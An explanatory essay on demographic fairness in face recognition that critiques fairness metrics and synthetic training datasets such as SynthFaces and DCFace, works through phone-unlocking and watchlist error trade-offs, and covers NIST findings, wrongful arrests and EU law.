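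The collapses may partly reflect the training or testing set-up. Training on real faces from CASIA-WebFace gave a TMR of only 15.9% in this study, but 83.44% in Wu and colleagues' Vec2Face paper. DCFace dropped from 81.0% to 0.1% when Korshunov and colleagues cut it from 54 images per person to 20, which they call surprising and do not explain. One possible cause is a small number of bad test images that score highly against each other. At a false match rate of 0.01%, the highest one in 10,000 non-mated scores determines the threshold, so a few such images could raise it enough that the network rejects most genuine pairs. At a false match rate of 0.1%, TMR recovered to 73.8% for the network trained on CASIA-WebFace and 57.8% for the one trained on the 32-image Stable Diffusion set, which fits this explanation.

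Whatever the cause, a small spread on RFW did not predict how well a network would perform on harder images. Korshunov and colleagues warn that developers need to check both.

### Subtracting the spread from the mean

To combine accuracy and fairness in one number, the researchers subtracted the standard deviation between groups from the mean accuracy, as the FRCSyn competitions did. The real WebFace42M subset scores 85.31 − 3.03 = 82.28. Among the synthetic sets, Stable Diffusion with 24 Arc2Face images per person scores highest at 77.49, followed by HyperFace at 77.31.

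Although these scores are nearly equal, the results differ greatly by group. HyperFace is 5.6 points better on Indian faces and 3.3 points worse on African ones. The winning set also reached a TMR of only 27.0% on IJB-C.

A more serious flaw is that the score can rise when one group does worse and nobody does better. Suppose there are *n* groups and one of them lies *z* standard deviations above the mean. Raising that group's accuracy by a small amount δ changes the score by about

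$$\frac{\delta}{n}(1-z)$$

so if *z* is greater than one, an improvement for that group *lowers* the score. In the WebFace42M results, Caucasian faces are 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If their accuracy fell by three points, from 90.12% to 87.12%, and the other groups stayed the same, the mean would fall to 84.56% and the standard deviation to 1.91 points. The score would rise from 82.28 to 82.65. The measure would therefore favour levelling down in this case.

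The score does at least penalise a network that is useless for everyone, which error ratios don't. Random guessing gives every group 50% accuracy and so scores 50, well below any of the networks here.

### Mixing real and synthetic faces

Atzori and colleagues show that balanced synthetic data can also widen the gap between the worst-served group and the others. They balanced three synthetic datasets at 1,250 people per ethnic group, removing people from larger groups and generating more for smaller ones. An ethnicity classifier guided the selection, and the generators needed no retraining. They then trained networks on the resulting sets of 5,000 people and compared them on RFW with a network trained on 5,000 real people from CASIA-WebFace, which is mostly Caucasian.

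| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gap, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, real, unbalanced | 81.31% | 80.61% | 89.78% | 84.60% | 9.2 |
| DCFace, balanced | 69.98% | 74.80% | 82.21% | 77.81% | 12.2 |
| IDiff-Face, balanced | 71.96% | 76.90% | 81.23% | 77.95% | 9.3 |
| GANControl, balanced | 57.95% | 64.41% | 66.01% | 63.65% | 8.1 |

With balanced DCFace, African faces lost 11.3 points and Caucasian faces 7.6, and the gap grew by three points. IDiff-Face left the gap about the same. The older GANControl generator narrowed it slightly, but by making accuracy very low for every group. These results are consistent with the finding that balancing DCFace evened out its false matches, because that study compared balanced with unbalanced DCFace. Balancing may make a synthetic dataset fairer but still leave it less fair than an unbalanced set of real photographs.

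Adding real faces appears to work much better at first. Atzori and colleagues compared a mixture of 5,000 real people from BUPT-Balancedface and 5,000 synthetic ones from balanced IDiff-Face with 10,000 people from BUPT-Balancedface alone. The mixture raised accuracy for every group, from 72.68% to 79.48% on African faces, 75.93% to 82.00% on Asian faces, 79.35% to 85.83% on Caucasian faces and 79.15% to 83.81% on Indian faces. The standard deviation between groups fell from 2.72 points to 2.33.

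However, the real-only baseline's average accuracy of 76.77% is suspiciously low, since Neto and colleagues reached 91.75% with 14,000 people from the same dataset. Something in the set-up probably suited BUPT-Balancedface badly, so almost any other faces might have helped. Training on all 10,000 people in CASIA-WebFace gave higher accuracy than the mixture for every group, from 86.31% on Asian faces to 93.95% on Caucasian ones, with a standard deviation of 2.91 points.

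The fairness gain also depended on how the training images were processed. When the researchers randomly changed the images' colour and geometry, accuracy on African faces fell from 79.48% to 76.65% with the IDiff-Face mixture. The standard deviation rose to 3.34 points, slightly higher than for the real-only set trained the same way. They conclude that adding balanced synthetic faces left fairness unchanged or worse in nearly all the mixtures they tried.

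Their second fairness measure, the skewed error ratio, needs correcting. They define it as the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's, the same formula as in *How Knowledge Distillation Mitigates the Synthetic Gap in Fair Face Recognition* (2024). They report 1.07 for the IDiff-Face mixture and 1.09 for the real-only set, which would make the mixture fairer. But those values match the ratio of the groups' accuracies. Using error rates gives 20.52/14.17 = 1.45 for the mixture and 27.32/20.65 = 1.32 for the real-only set, so the real-only set is fairer by this measure.

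### SynthFaces: balance against image quality

Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, published the newest balanced dataset in October 2026. They intended it mainly for training image generators, but also tested face recognition. They built it in three steps:

1. A small model called ID-Flow produces embeddings for a chosen race, age and gender. It learned from about 50,000 embeddings of real people. In training, it sees points along the shortest arc between a random point on the sphere of embeddings and a real embedding, and learns which way to move from each. To create a new person, it starts from a random point and follows the directions it has learned.
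2. Arc2Face turns each embedding into a portrait. The researchers made about 28,000 portraits and kept about 15,000 of them.
3. Two further generators place each person in about ten different scenes, for a total of 150,000 captioned images.

Discarding portraits in the second step made the dataset less balanced. The researchers first dropped about 3,000 images with unusual colour or detail. They then had several AI models vote on whether each face matched its intended labels and whether it had visible defects. Finally, they removed people who looked too much like someone else in the dataset. These lookalikes were concentrated in races and ages that were rare in ID-Flow's training data.

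The researchers measured imbalance by how far the shares *p*_k of the *K* groups depart from equality:

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln(Kp_k)$$

This measure of imbalance is zero when all the groups are equally common. Before filtering, it was almost zero for age, race and gender. Afterwards it was 0.004 for gender, which corresponds to a split of about 54% to 46%, and 0.007 for race. For age it was 0.121, about what it would be if one of nine age groups were missing and the rest were equally common. ID-Flow could generate equal numbers of faces for every group, but the number of usable, distinct faces still varied between groups. Image quality improved after filtering, with FID falling from 65.6 to 57.7.

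Even so, SynthFaces remained much better balanced than FFHQ or HyperFace. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried balanced prompts, as in FairFaceGen, with a newer version of Flux. Among 1,000 people generated this way, the average distance from each person to their closest lookalike was 0.20, versus 0.75 for ID-Flow. Prompts can apparently produce the right labels but give many people nearly the same face, which may partly explain FairFaceGen's low accuracy.

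### Near-equal errors from an inaccurate network

For the recognition test, Karpukhin and colleagues generated a separate set of 500,000 images of 10,000 people. They compared a network trained on these images with ones trained on HyperFace and Vec2Face. Their fairness measure divides each racial group's false non-match rate (FNMR) by the overall FNMR and takes the highest ratio. A value of one means all groups have the same FNMR. The figures below are for a false match rate of 0.1%, and BFW is the test set with eight groups defined by ethnicity and gender.

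| Training set | Mean accuracy, five benchmarks | Highest FNMR ratio, five benchmarks | Highest FNMR ratio, BFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | 76.4% | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| HyperFace | 88.4% | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Vec2Face | 93.5% | 1.53 | 1.06 |

SynthFaces has the most equal ratios and by far the lowest accuracy. Its results aren't directly comparable with Vec2Face's, because the SynthFaces network has 100 layers and the Vec2Face network has 50, and the datasets differ greatly in size. The Vec2Face set has 15 million images of 300,000 people, although Karpukhin and colleagues describe it as about 300,000 images.

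But these differences don't explain the gap. With only 500,000 images, Wu and colleagues reached 92.00% with a 50-layer network and 92.49% with a 100-layer one. They also list 91.73% for a dataset of the same size made with Arc2Face, the generator used for SynthFaces.

The SynthFaces paper suggests in its main text that a more balanced dataset may lower accuracy on standard benchmarks, while an appendix caption attributes the result to the network's "earlier training stage". Balance is unlikely to have caused a 16-point loss, since balancing DCFace lowered accuracy by less than one point. Unfinished training is more plausible, but it would mean that the fairness results compare one partly trained network with two fully trained ones.

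### Why error ratios look better when accuracy is low

The FNMR ratio has a ceiling that makes inaccurate networks look fair. No group's FNMR can be more than 100%, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{FNMR}_g}{\mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}}}\le\frac{1}{\mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}}}$$

If a network wrongly rejects 90% of all mated pairs, the ratio can't exceed 1.11, however unfair the network is. If it rejects 2%, the ratio could reach 50. Suppose a poor network recognises 12% of mated pairs in one group and 8% in another of equal size. The ratio is 92/90, or 1.02, although the network recognises people in the first group 50% more often. A good network that rejects 2% in one group and 4% in the other has a ratio of 1.33, although the gap between the groups is two percentage points instead of four.

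Karpukhin and colleagues don't report the FNMRs behind their ratios, but their accuracy figures set a rough minimum. When a test has equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, accuracy at any threshold is 1 − (FMR + FNMR)/2. The reported accuracy *A* comes from approximately the best threshold, so accuracy at a stricter one can't be much higher. At a false match rate of 0.1%, this gives

$$\mathrm{FNMR}\ge 2(1-A)-0.001$$

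The SynthFaces network's accuracy on CPLFW was 67.9%, so it must have rejected at least about 64% of mated pairs, which means the ratio cannot exceed 1.56.

The true FNMR was probably much higher. The paper also reports that a random mated pair outscores a random non-mated pair 74.1% of the time on CPLFW. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, the FNMR would be about 98%, which would cap the ratio at about 1.02. The reported ratio was 1.003. Vec2Face's ratio on the same test was 1.397, which is possible only if its FNMR was below 72%. So part of SynthFaces' apparent advantage, and perhaps most of it on this test, could come from rejecting nearly all mated pairs.

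When comparing groups, Wu and colleagues ignored every TMR below 60% because such results are hard to interpret. The SynthFaces network's minimum TMR, calculated from its accuracy, would fall below that limit on four of the five benchmarks, all except LFW.

Dividing the worst group's error rate by the best group's has the same weakness. Huber and colleagues compared networks trained on SynFace, a synthetic dataset from 2021, with networks trained on the real faces in CASIA-WebFace. On RFW, SynFace had a lower error ratio (1.34 versus 2.10), which suggests that it is fairer, but a higher standard deviation (3.76 versus 3.15 points), which suggests the opposite. Accuracy with SynFace was 59.75% on African faces and 70.05% on Caucasian faces, compared with 85.52% and 92.52% with CASIA-WebFace. SynFace's error rates were so high in every group that a gap of ten points had little effect on the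 ratio.

On BFW, SynFace did better on both measures. Huber and colleagues suggest that its inconsistent labels may have taught the network to rely less on ethnicity. On average, only 73% of a SynFace person's images had that person's most common apparent ethnicity, compared with 92% in CASIA-WebFace. But average accuracy was 75.77% with SynFace and 91.48% with CASIA-WebFace, so the smaller differences between groups may just reflect a weaker network.

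*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) gives an extreme example, outside synthetic data, of a model with similar error rates across groups but poor accuracy. It tested how well eight general-purpose AI models and one specialised in faces could rate the likelihood that two photographs showed the same person. On RFW, Ovis1.5 had the most equal false match rates across groups, with a Gini index of 0.020, but it was barely better than chance, with a 49.2% error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had an error rate of 29.5% and a much less equal Gini index of 0.293. On IJB-C, however, FaceLLM-8B was the most accurate model, with an error rate of only 5.1%, and also had the most equal false match rates for men and women at the equal-error threshold, with a Gini index of 0.004.

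## When is a fairer but less accurate system worth having?

A fairer but less accurate system is worth having if the errors it prevents do more harm than the errors it adds. That is more likely in a police watchlist search, where a false match can lead to an arrest, than on a phone, where most errors only make the owner type a passcode. A smaller accuracy gap between groups is not enough by itself, because a system can close the gap just by becoming less accurate for the group it served better.

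### The levelling-down objection

Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1% of one group's mated pairs and 2% of another's, and a developer replaces it with one that rejects 2% of both. The gap has gone, but the second group has gained nothing and the first is worse off. If equality is good in itself, the new system must be better in at least one way. Critics who raise the levelling-down objection ask how that can be, when it is better for nobody.

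Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that levelling down is common because most fairness metrics measure only the gap between groups. They don't rule it out, but they find that researchers rarely take the measurements needed to justify it. They propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead. For example, a developer might require a true match rate (TMR) of at least 98% for every group, and it wouldn't matter if one group reached 99.5%.

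Some measures even count good results as bias. The one that Elobaid and colleagues propose gives each group a score of

$$\mathrm{SED}_g=\left|1-\frac{\mathrm{FMR}_g}{\mathrm{FMR}_{\text{all}}}\right|+\left|1-\frac{\mathrm{FNMR}_g}{\mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}}}\right|$$

A group with half the overall rate of both errors scores 1, and so does a group with one and a half times the overall rate. The researchers chose this deliberately, but it means halving one group's errors can make a system look more biased.

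One reply to the objection is that institutions should treat people equally even when doing so doesn't make anyone better off. If police cameras wrongly flag one ethnic group ten times as often as another, members of that group may reasonably conclude that the police care less about whether they are stopped by mistake. This reply is stronger when applied to the police than to a phone manufacturer. But it is hard to see how wrongly flagging more people from the other group would show more concern for anyone. A more practical reply is that if everyone faced the same risk, the better-served group would have a reason to demand repairs. It might do so, but this is a guess about politics.

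The other replies concern harm. A false match can be much worse than a false rejection, and the same error can be worse for someone whose group already gets stopped or searched more often. These are reasons to accept lower accuracy when it reduces harm to the worse-served group, but not when it helps nobody.

### Counting the errors on a phone and a watchlist

This invented example shows how much the answer depends on how the system is used. A network serves two groups, A and B, and its false match rate (FMR) is ten times as high within B as within A. The developer could replace it with a levelled-down network, raise the match threshold for everyone, or give each group its own threshold.

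| System | FMR: A | B | FNMR: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 2% |
| Levelled down | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Higher threshold for all | 1 in 12.6 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Separate thresholds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 4.2% |

(The last two rows assume bell-shaped scores, with the mated curve one and a half times as wide as the non-mated one.)

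For the phone, suppose each group has 1,000 owners who each unlock their phones 50 times a day. For the watchlist, suppose a camera scans 10,000 people from each group in a day and compares them with a list of 5,000 people from each group. Ten of the passers-by in each group really are on the list. If the network never confuses people from different groups, the expected daily numbers are:

| System | Owners' attempts refused: A | B | False alerts: A | B | Listed people missed: A | B |
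|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Levelled down | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Higher threshold for all | 1,140 | 2,100 | 4 | 50 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Separate thresholds | 500 | 2,100 | 50 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

For unlocking phones, the original system is best. False matches hardly matter, because even if strangers tried to unlock 100 phones in each group, the expected number of successes would be at most 0.001. Every alternative refuses more genuine owners and adds almost no security. Members of Group B can still fairly complain that they are refused twice as often, but the remedy is a network that recognises them better.

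On the watchlist, raising the threshold for everyone prevents 496 of the 550 false alerts but misses an additional 0.35 listed people a day. That is about 1,400 false alerts avoided for every extra person missed. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on who is on the list and what happens after an alert. The trade-off would be easy to defend for a list of shoplifters and harder for a list of people planning an attack.

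The higher threshold would also look less fair when measured by the ratio of false match rates, which rises from 10 to 12.6, even though both groups have far fewer false alerts. Separate thresholds make the ratio exactly one but give group A 46 more false alerts than the higher threshold does. The levelled-down network is the worst choice for the watchlist because it adds 450 false alerts in group A and prevents none in group B.

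### Who bears the harm

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) makes a similar distinction between uses. When a pharmacist uses face recognition to dispense drugs, nearly every attempt is genuine, so a missed match is mostly an inconvenience. When a stadium checks faces against a watchlist, almost no one scanned is on the list, and false positives harm bystanders.

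Who is in the database also affects which group gets more errors, but this doesn't always outweigh differences in the algorithm's error rates between groups. In one of NIST's worked examples, a database has 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the FMR is one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men. Searching for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database produces about 200 false positives for the women and eight for the men.

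A false match can do serious harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system's false positive rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl.

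Equalising error rates at a threshold would not prevent every such case, because police have often searched without a threshold. As NIST explains, the software then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database. When the person isn't there, every candidate is wrong, whatever their group, and only a human investigator can clear them. Better checks on what police do with a candidate might prevent more wrongful arrests than a fairer network would.

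### Telling a real trade-off from a poor method

When a method reduces both accuracy and the gap between demographic groups, researchers often call this a trade-off. They can check by plotting each method's accuracy against its gap. If another method is more accurate and has a smaller gap, the first method's losses were avoidable. The methods that no other method beats on both counts form the Pareto frontier, and only a choice between two of those is a trade-off. The frontier includes only the methods people have tried, so a better one may still turn up.

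Plotting the groups' accuracies against each other also helps, because average accuracy and the gap between groups can hide losses for everyone. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, did this for networks that predict attributes of celebrities' faces, such as whether someone wears glasses. They tested a wide range of existing fairness methods, including adversarial training and oversampling. All of them lowered accuracy for the worst-served group, even when the usual measures of fairness improved.

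Their explanation divides each group's errors into three parts. *N* is the error due to inconsistent labels, *B* is the error due to a model too simple to fit the data, and *V* is the error due to learning from a limited sample. The expected gap between groups A and B is

$$E_{\text{fair}}=\left|N_A+B_A+V_A-(N_B+B_B+V_B)\right|$$

Large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so if each image has one fixed label, *N* and *B* are close to zero and the gap comes almost entirely from *V*. A penalty for unequal errors on the training images then has almost nothing to correct. It may narrow the gap on new images only by making the network less accurate overall.

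The remedy for *V* is more varied data. Zietlow and colleagues made extra images by blending similar faces inside an image generator. This raised accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9% for the worse-served of two groups, and from 89.4% to 89.6% on average. But the difference between the groups' true positive rates, a standard measure of unfairness, grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points.

They found a trade-off when they divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the attribute in question. Adding images for whichever group was doing worst raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. They recommend judging a system by its accuracy on the worst-served group and collecting more data for that group. Neither result is about recognising individuals, but the advice suits face recognition, where a network can also fit its training set closely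 and still do badly on new people.

### Distillation: a smaller gap with losses for both sexes

Some methods try to reduce bias without changing the training photographs. In *Distill and De-bias*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) noticed that an ArcFace network attended to different parts of men's and women's faces. They tried to make the network treat both alike through distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network.

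1. They trained a teacher on photographs of men only.
2. They copied it to make a student and trained the student on photographs of women. The loss kept the student's embedding of each photograph, *f*_s, close to the teacher's embedding of the same photograph, *f*_t:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\left(1-\frac{f_s\cdot f_t}{\lVert f_s\rVert\,\lVert f_t\rVert}\right)$$

3. They copied the student and trained the copy on everyone, this time with the first student as the teacher.

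The first term is the ordinary loss for telling people apart, and λ sets how strongly the student must imitate the teacher. The network after the second step is called D&D, and the one after the third is D&D++. The researchers trained all the networks on BUPT-Balancedface and compared them on IJB-C with PASS, their earlier adversarial method, and with simply hiding the hair in the test images. These are the TMRs at an FMR of 0.1%:

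| Method | Overall | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, unchanged | 94.4% | 94.6% | 92.8% | 1.7 |
| Hair hidden | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.6% | 0.4 |
| D&D++ | 92.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 0.2 |
| PASS | 90.9% | 91.6% | 90.2% | 1.3 |
| D&D | 88.9% | 88.9% | 89.7% | 0.9 |

(Some gaps differ slightly from the rates shown because of rounding.)

D&D++ is more accurate than PASS and D&D and has a smaller gap, so the extra accuracy they lose is avoidable. Hiding the hair is a little more accurate than D&D++ but leaves a slightly larger gap, so choosing between them at this FMR involves a trade-off. At an FMR of 0.001%, however, hiding the hair lowers men's TMR to 41.2% and widens the gap to 41 points, so a method's place on the frontier can depend on the threshold.

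None of the methods in the table helps women, whom the system already serves worse. D&D++ lowers their TMR by one point at an FMR of 0.1%, and from 84.1% to 80.0% at an FMR of 0.001%. At the stricter setting, men's TMR falls further, from 88.4% to 80.3%, so the gap between the sexes shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.3 only because both groups lose accuracy and men lose more.

The researchers' summary score hides this. It subtracts the proportional loss in TMR from the proportional reduction in the gap:

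$$\mathrm{BPC}=\frac{\mathrm{Gap}-\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{new}}}{\mathrm{Gap}}-\frac{\mathrm{TMR}-\mathrm{TMR}_{\text{new}}}{\mathrm{TMR}}$$

D&D++ scores 0.89 at the stricter setting, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than the original network. Under this scoring formula, halving a two-point gap would offset losing half of all correct matches.

The results for skin tone are slightly better. At an FMR of 1%, D&D++ lowered the TMR for people with light skin from 96.4% to 95.4% and left it at about 95% for people with dark skin. At an FMR of 0.01%, both groups lost accuracy.

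The gaps between men and women in these tests may not match those when the system is in use. At a single threshold, the overall TMR must lie between men's and women's, because both images in a mated pair show the same person. But at an FMR of 0.001%, the overall TMR for D&D++ is 82.5%, higher than for either sex. Dhar and colleagues must therefore have used different thresholds for men and women, which hides any difference between men's and women's false match rates at a shared threshold.

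### Separate thresholds and calibrated scores

Giving each group its own threshold is the most direct way to equalise false match rates. The network stays the same, and developers only need enough labelled non-mated pairs to find the right threshold for each group. Raising a group's threshold also increases its false non-match rate, by an amount that depends on how much the group's mated and non-mated scores overlap. In the invented example, lowering group B's false match rate to group A's raises B's false non-match rate from 2% to 4.2%. Separate thresholds can equalise one type of error, but usually not both without a better network.

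Score calibration does something similar by changing the scores instead of the thresholds. Suppose a score of 0.60 means a 99% chance of a match in one group and a 90% chance in another. A calibrated system converts both scores to those probabilities and uses a single threshold. If the conversion keeps scores in the same order within each group, it can't reduce the overlap between the scores of mated and non-mated pairs in that group. Overall accuracy may still rise, because scores from different groups become comparable. Developers can also calibrate scores separately for each cluster of similar embeddings, which doesn't require race or gender labels, but the clusters may not match the groups the system serves badly.

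Both methods are harder to use in practice than on a benchmark. NIST notes that a system usually has one fixed threshold because it can't reconfigure itself for whoever is in the photograph. To do so, it would need to guess the person's group, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. People of mixed ancestry may not fit any of the groups. A watchlist system could avoid some guessing by setting the threshold according to the listed person's record, since most false matches occur between people in the same group. A phone could set a threshold for its owner without any demographic label by comparing the owner's template with a sample of strangers' templates.

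The main objection is that separate thresholds treat people differently because of their race or gender. The system could accept one pair of photographs and reject another with the same score. Supporters can answer that a single threshold already treats the groups differently in effect, because the same score is weaker evidence of identity in one group than in another. The disagreement is about whether equal treatment means the same rule or the same risk of error. NIST avoids it by advising operators to set one threshold for the group with the most false positives. That limits false matches in every group, but it also makes the system miss more true matches in every group.

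### Are the most accurate algorithms also the fairest?

High accuracy and small gaps between demographic groups can go together, but one doesn't guarantee the other. In 2019, NIST found that the one-to-many algorithms with the most equal false positive rates were also among the most accurate. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition systems, reported in August that its algorithm ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches and in the "top tier" for equal false positive rates. That is the company's own summary, but it fits the earlier finding.

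Many accurate algorithms still have large gaps in error rates between demographic groups. NIST's December 2025 guide describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says their error rates generally differ by group, with much larger differences in false positives than in false negatives. In its demographic tests of one-to-many search, one algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. The database had 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference.

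The differences can be even larger when age is included. For one algorithm with a nominal false match rate of three in 100,000, the actual rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. NIST blames the lack of diversity in training data and training methods that don't aim for equal false positive rates.

Buyers therefore can't assume that the top-ranked algorithm has small gaps, but they needn't accept poor accuracy to get them. They can first look for an algorithm that does well on both, and consider a less accurate one only if none suits their use.

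### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The same ban covers biometric data used to identify someone, including face templates. Gender and age aren't specially protected, so checking for a gap between men and women is legally easier than checking for one between ethnic groups. Police forces follow a separate directive, which allows them to process specially protected data only when strictly necessary.

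By contrast, the AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or require equal error rates. A watchlist search is high-risk because it identifies people at a distance, and police may run one live in public places only for a few serious purposes. Unlocking a phone is not high-risk, because it only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

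To make these checks possible, the Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data such as ethnicity in exceptional cases. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends. As adopted, the Act gave no such permission for phone unlocking. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to systems that aren't high-risk, with similar safeguards. It also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

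### Measuring bias without keeping the labels

Developers can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each. Privacy rules discourage them from collecting that information, and removing the demographic signal from templates makes the information harder to recover later. An operator who stored only templates with gender removed could not use them to check whether the system was rejecting women more often than men.

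To be about 95% confident that a group's FMR is below one in 100,000, a tester needs to compare about 300,000 labelled, independent non-mated pairs and find no false matches. About 775 people can form that many pairs, but pairs that share a person aren't independent, so the test needs more people. It needs enough people from every group, and from combinations such as older Black women if the developer wants to check those.

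Guessing ethnicity with a classifier doesn't avoid the problem, because the guesses are themselves data about ethnic origin. The classifier may also make more mistakes with some groups. NIST has no detailed ethnicity records, so it uses country of birth instead and chooses countries with little recent immigration from other continents. That works for immigration photographs but would be much less useful for people born in London or Paris.

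A more practical solution is to keep the test data separate from the system. Volunteers can give photographs and demographic details to an independent laboratory, as in the National Physical Laboratory's test of British police software. The laboratory can run the finished system on the photographs and publish the error rates for each group without giving the demographic details to the operator. The operator can then store templates with little demographic information and still know how the system performed for each group in the test. But volunteers' photographs may be better than those from a street camera, so the laboratory also needs to test images like the ones the system will process.
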